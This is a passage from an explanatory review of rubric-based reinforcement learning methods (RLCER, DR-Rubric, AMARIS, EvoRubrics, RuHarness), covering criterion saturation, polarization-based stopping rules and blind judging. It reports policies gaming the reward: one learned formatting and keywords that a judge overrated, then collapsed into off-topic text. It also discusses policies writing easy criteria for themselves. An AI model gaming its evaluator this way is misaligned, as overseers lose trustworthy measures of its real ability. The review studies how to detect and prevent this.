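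Even a strict minimum of five criteria wouldn't prevent repetition. Five rewordings of a criterion that has an 80 per cent chance of being valid have an expected valid share of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the best five different criteria. R-Zero subtracts reward for near-copies of a question, but RLCER has no such penalty for criteria. The published example has five criteria, the fewest the prompt allows. One example doesn't show a trend, and Sheng and colleagues don't report how the average number changed during training.

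### Evidence on saturation

A criterion is saturated when every rollout satisfies it. It adds the same amount to every reward, so it gives no signal. RLCER discards saturated criteria, so few criteria will remain if the policy keeps writing ones that its solutions already meet.

To test whether the validity reward prevents this, Sheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without it, the model earned only the format reward for writing rubrics. Its average reward for reasoning rose during training, so its solutions were meeting the criteria more easily, but the correlation between meeting a criterion and being correct stayed flat. With the validity reward, the correlation rose and the reward for reasoning fell. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems also rose more steadily and ended higher.

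This suggests that the validity reward kept the criteria demanding, but the rising correlation is weak evidence because the policy was rewarded for something close to it. Sheng and colleagues don't report the share of criteria that every solution met, which would measure saturation directly. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because it is measured against reference answers.

Compared with training on final answers alone, RLCER raised the average score on seven tests from 46.9 to 48.3 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1 to 42.9 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost 1.8 points on medical questions. The results table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, so gains this small could partly be due to chance.

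Sheng and colleagues also trained a model using only the reward for reasoning. Its accuracy improved on the two tests they show, while a model that received random rewards didn't improve and suddenly got worse around step 200. The criteria therefore carried useful information. Training still depended on the correct answers, though, because they determined which criteria were valid.

Before this training began, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 solutions and 20,000 rubrics from a stronger model, because small models couldn't reliably follow the instructions for both roles.

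### DR-Rubric: research before writing the rubric

RLCER needs problems with known answers. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) train models on research, medical and scientific questions and on long writing tasks. They argue that working out what a good answer must contain is itself a research task, so the model searches for evidence before it writes the rubric.

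For each of 1,000 prompts, the model runs up to ten rounds of searches for relevant facts and common mistakes. It then turns this evidence into a rubric of about ten pass-or-fail criteria. A judge model, which Mei and colleagues don't name, checks each answer against each criterion, and the answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. GRPO trains the policy on groups of four answers. The trained policy then researches and writes new rubrics for the same prompts, and training repeats.

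DR-Rubric gives no reward for writing rubrics, so training never directly favours easy criteria. But the same weights generate both the answers and the rubrics, so training on answers can change the rubrics too.

The documents the model searches are the only outside influence on the rubrics, and nothing checks whether it interprets them correctly. In one first-round rubric, a stroke-prevention criterion called for overlapping treatment with warfarin and a newer anticoagulant, which conflicts with standard practice. The policy could earn reward by repeating this mistake. The second-round rubric for the same question corrected it, but Mei and colleagues don't report how often later rubrics corrected errors or introduced new ones.

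### Three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model

Mei and colleagues ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model and compared the results with those from single rounds that used rubrics from other sources. The table averages three tests of each kind.

| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The training datasets | 51.0 | 68.9 |
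| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

Rubrics written by the policy raised its average score on multiple-choice tests, which are graded with answer keys, by 4.2 points. On research tasks, three rounds with its own rubrics gained only 1.0 point, while one round with GPT-5's rubrics gained 2.8. The tests are also noisy. The third-round model scored between 80.0 and 85.0 on one multiple-choice test, depending on how many questions the researchers used.

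The rubrics showed no sign of becoming emptier over these three rounds. They still had about ten criteria each, and the share of rubrics with a numerical threshold rose from 3.8 to 40.2 per cent. The increase shows that the wording became more precise, but not that the rubrics improved, since a specific number can still be wrong or irrelevant.

A better test of the rubrics is to train another model on them. Mei and colleagues retrained the starting model using only the third-round rubrics. On every test, it scored within 1.5 points of the model that had trained for all three rounds, so the gains didn't depend on the extra training. It averaged 49.7 on research tasks and 72.4 on multiple-choice tests, compared with 48.7 and 72.8 after training on the first-round rubrics. The later rubrics were therefore not clearly better than the first ones, although Mei and colleagues conclude that they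 had improved.

### Five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model

As a stress test, Mei and colleagues continued for five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model. They also tracked polarization, their term for the share of answers that score 0 or at least 0.99.

| Round | Average reward | Polarization | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.054 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 51.1 |
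| 4 | 0.66 | 0.249 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.767 | Training collapsed |

From the first round to the third, the reward doubled while performance hardly changed. In the fourth round, the reward rose again and performance collapsed. The model wrote coherent but off-topic text. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the model learning features the judge scored highly, such as formatting and keywords. In the fifth round, the four answers in each group became nearly identical, so every advantage was zero and the policy stopped learning.

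They propose stopping when polarization in round *n*, written $P_n$, satisfies

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\; 2P_{n-1})$$

In this run, the rule gives a warning after the third round, just before the collapse. Mei and colleagues report that it also works for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose performance fell in the third round. But that model's polarization rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, which is well below the minimum threshold of 0.15, so the rule as published wouldn't have stopped that run.

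The collapse may have happened because the policy wrote easier or less relevant criteria, or because it learned to write answers that the judge overrates, as Zhou's policies did. The policy that wrote the fourth-round rubrics still scored 51.1 on research tasks, so it hadn't obviously lost the ability to recognise a good answer. Training the starting model on those rubrics would help separate the explanations. If that model also lost the ability to do research tasks, the rubrics would be the likely cause.

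### Separate writers, opposing writers and blind judges

One way to prevent such drift is to have a model outside the training loop write the rubrics. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy while GPT-5.1 revised the rubrics and a third model scored the policy's answers. The system stores a diagnosis of each answer, including signs of reward hacking, and a record of each rubric change. Before making another change, GPT-5.1 checks these records for earlier occurrences of the same problem.

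Wu and colleagues compared different ways of using a shared rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the policy scored 38.9 per cent with the initial rubric frozen, 39.1 per cent with updates that didn't use the stored records, and 41.2 per cent with the full system. It scored 40.9 per cent when the researchers took the final rubric from a full run and kept it fixed throughout training. Across seven tests, continued updates gained at most 0.4 points over this fixed rubric. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding better criteria, not from changing them as the policy improves. A developer could let a rubric adapt in one run, inspect it, and freeze it for the next.

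EvoRubrics, from Ding and colleagues, instead sets the rubric writer against the model that answers. The writer has its own add-on weights and is rewarded for spreading out scores, so a saturated criterion adds nothing to that reward. Medical answers improved under this kind of reward, but SERA's agents got worse. RLCER's validity test is stricter because it checks whether differences between solutions match differences in correctness.

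If the judge can see which attempts succeeded, it can undermine that test by finding fault with every failed attempt, which makes any criterion appear to predict failure. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, therefore hide the outcome from the judge. Their method, RuHarness, improves an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. The same model performs the tasks, writes the criteria, judges the attempts and proposes changes to the harness, but its weights never change.

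For each criterion, the judge marks an attempt as satisfying it, violating it, or never reaching the situation it describes. The method rejects new criteria that rarely apply, that failed attempts don't violate, or that successful and failed attempts violate alike. It keeps a change to the harness only if performance improves by a set margin on separate validation tasks, so lenient judging alone can't get a change accepted.

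With the larger of two models, average success on unseen tasks rose from 44.2 to 53.7 per cent, compared with 49.2 for the best competing method. With the smaller one, it rose from 24.5 to 38.0 per cent, compared with 32.7. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the blind judge contributes. Hiding the outcome from the judge also leaves clues to it in the record, such as a failed test near the end of an attempt.

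### Why every attempt passes

Saturation can mean that the policy has improved or that the criterion was empty. An empty criterion needs replacing, but one the policy has mastered may still be useful if the old mistake returns.

The current pass rate can't distinguish these cases, because it is 100 per cent in both. A developer can tell them apart by saving attempts from the start of training and having a frozen judge apply the same criterion to old and new attempts. An outside check must also measure real success at both points. For a coding agent's criterion "the test reproduces the bug", the results might look like this:

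| Cause of saturation | Old attempts that pass | New attempts that pass | Real success, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | 30% | 100% | 25%, then 70% |
| The criterion was empty | 100% | 100% | Any values |
| The policy learned to satisfy the judge | 30% | 100% | 25%, then 25% |

The outside check is necessary because improvement and deception produce the same pass rates. Real success on the whole task can also rise for unrelated reasons, so the best check tests the criterion itself, for example by running the agent's test on the code before and after a known fix.

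RLCER's validity test discards a saturated criterion whatever the cause. RuHarness uses its history to distinguish roughly between causes. It rejects criteria that were never informative, but makes a criterion dormant if attempts once violated it and no longer do, and can reactivate it if the failure returns. AMARIS raises its standards only when a language model judges, from the system's records, that the policy has mastered the easier requirements.

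When the policy keeps writing new rubrics, a developer also has to score old answers with the new ones. In the five-round DR-Rubric run, the average reward rose from 0.24 in the first round to 0.66 in the fourth. If first-round answers also scored about 0.66 on the fourth-round rubrics, the rubrics had become easier. If they still scored about 0.24, the policy had learned to meet the new criteria, and its collapse on research tasks would mean that those criteria or the judge no longer measured what mattered.
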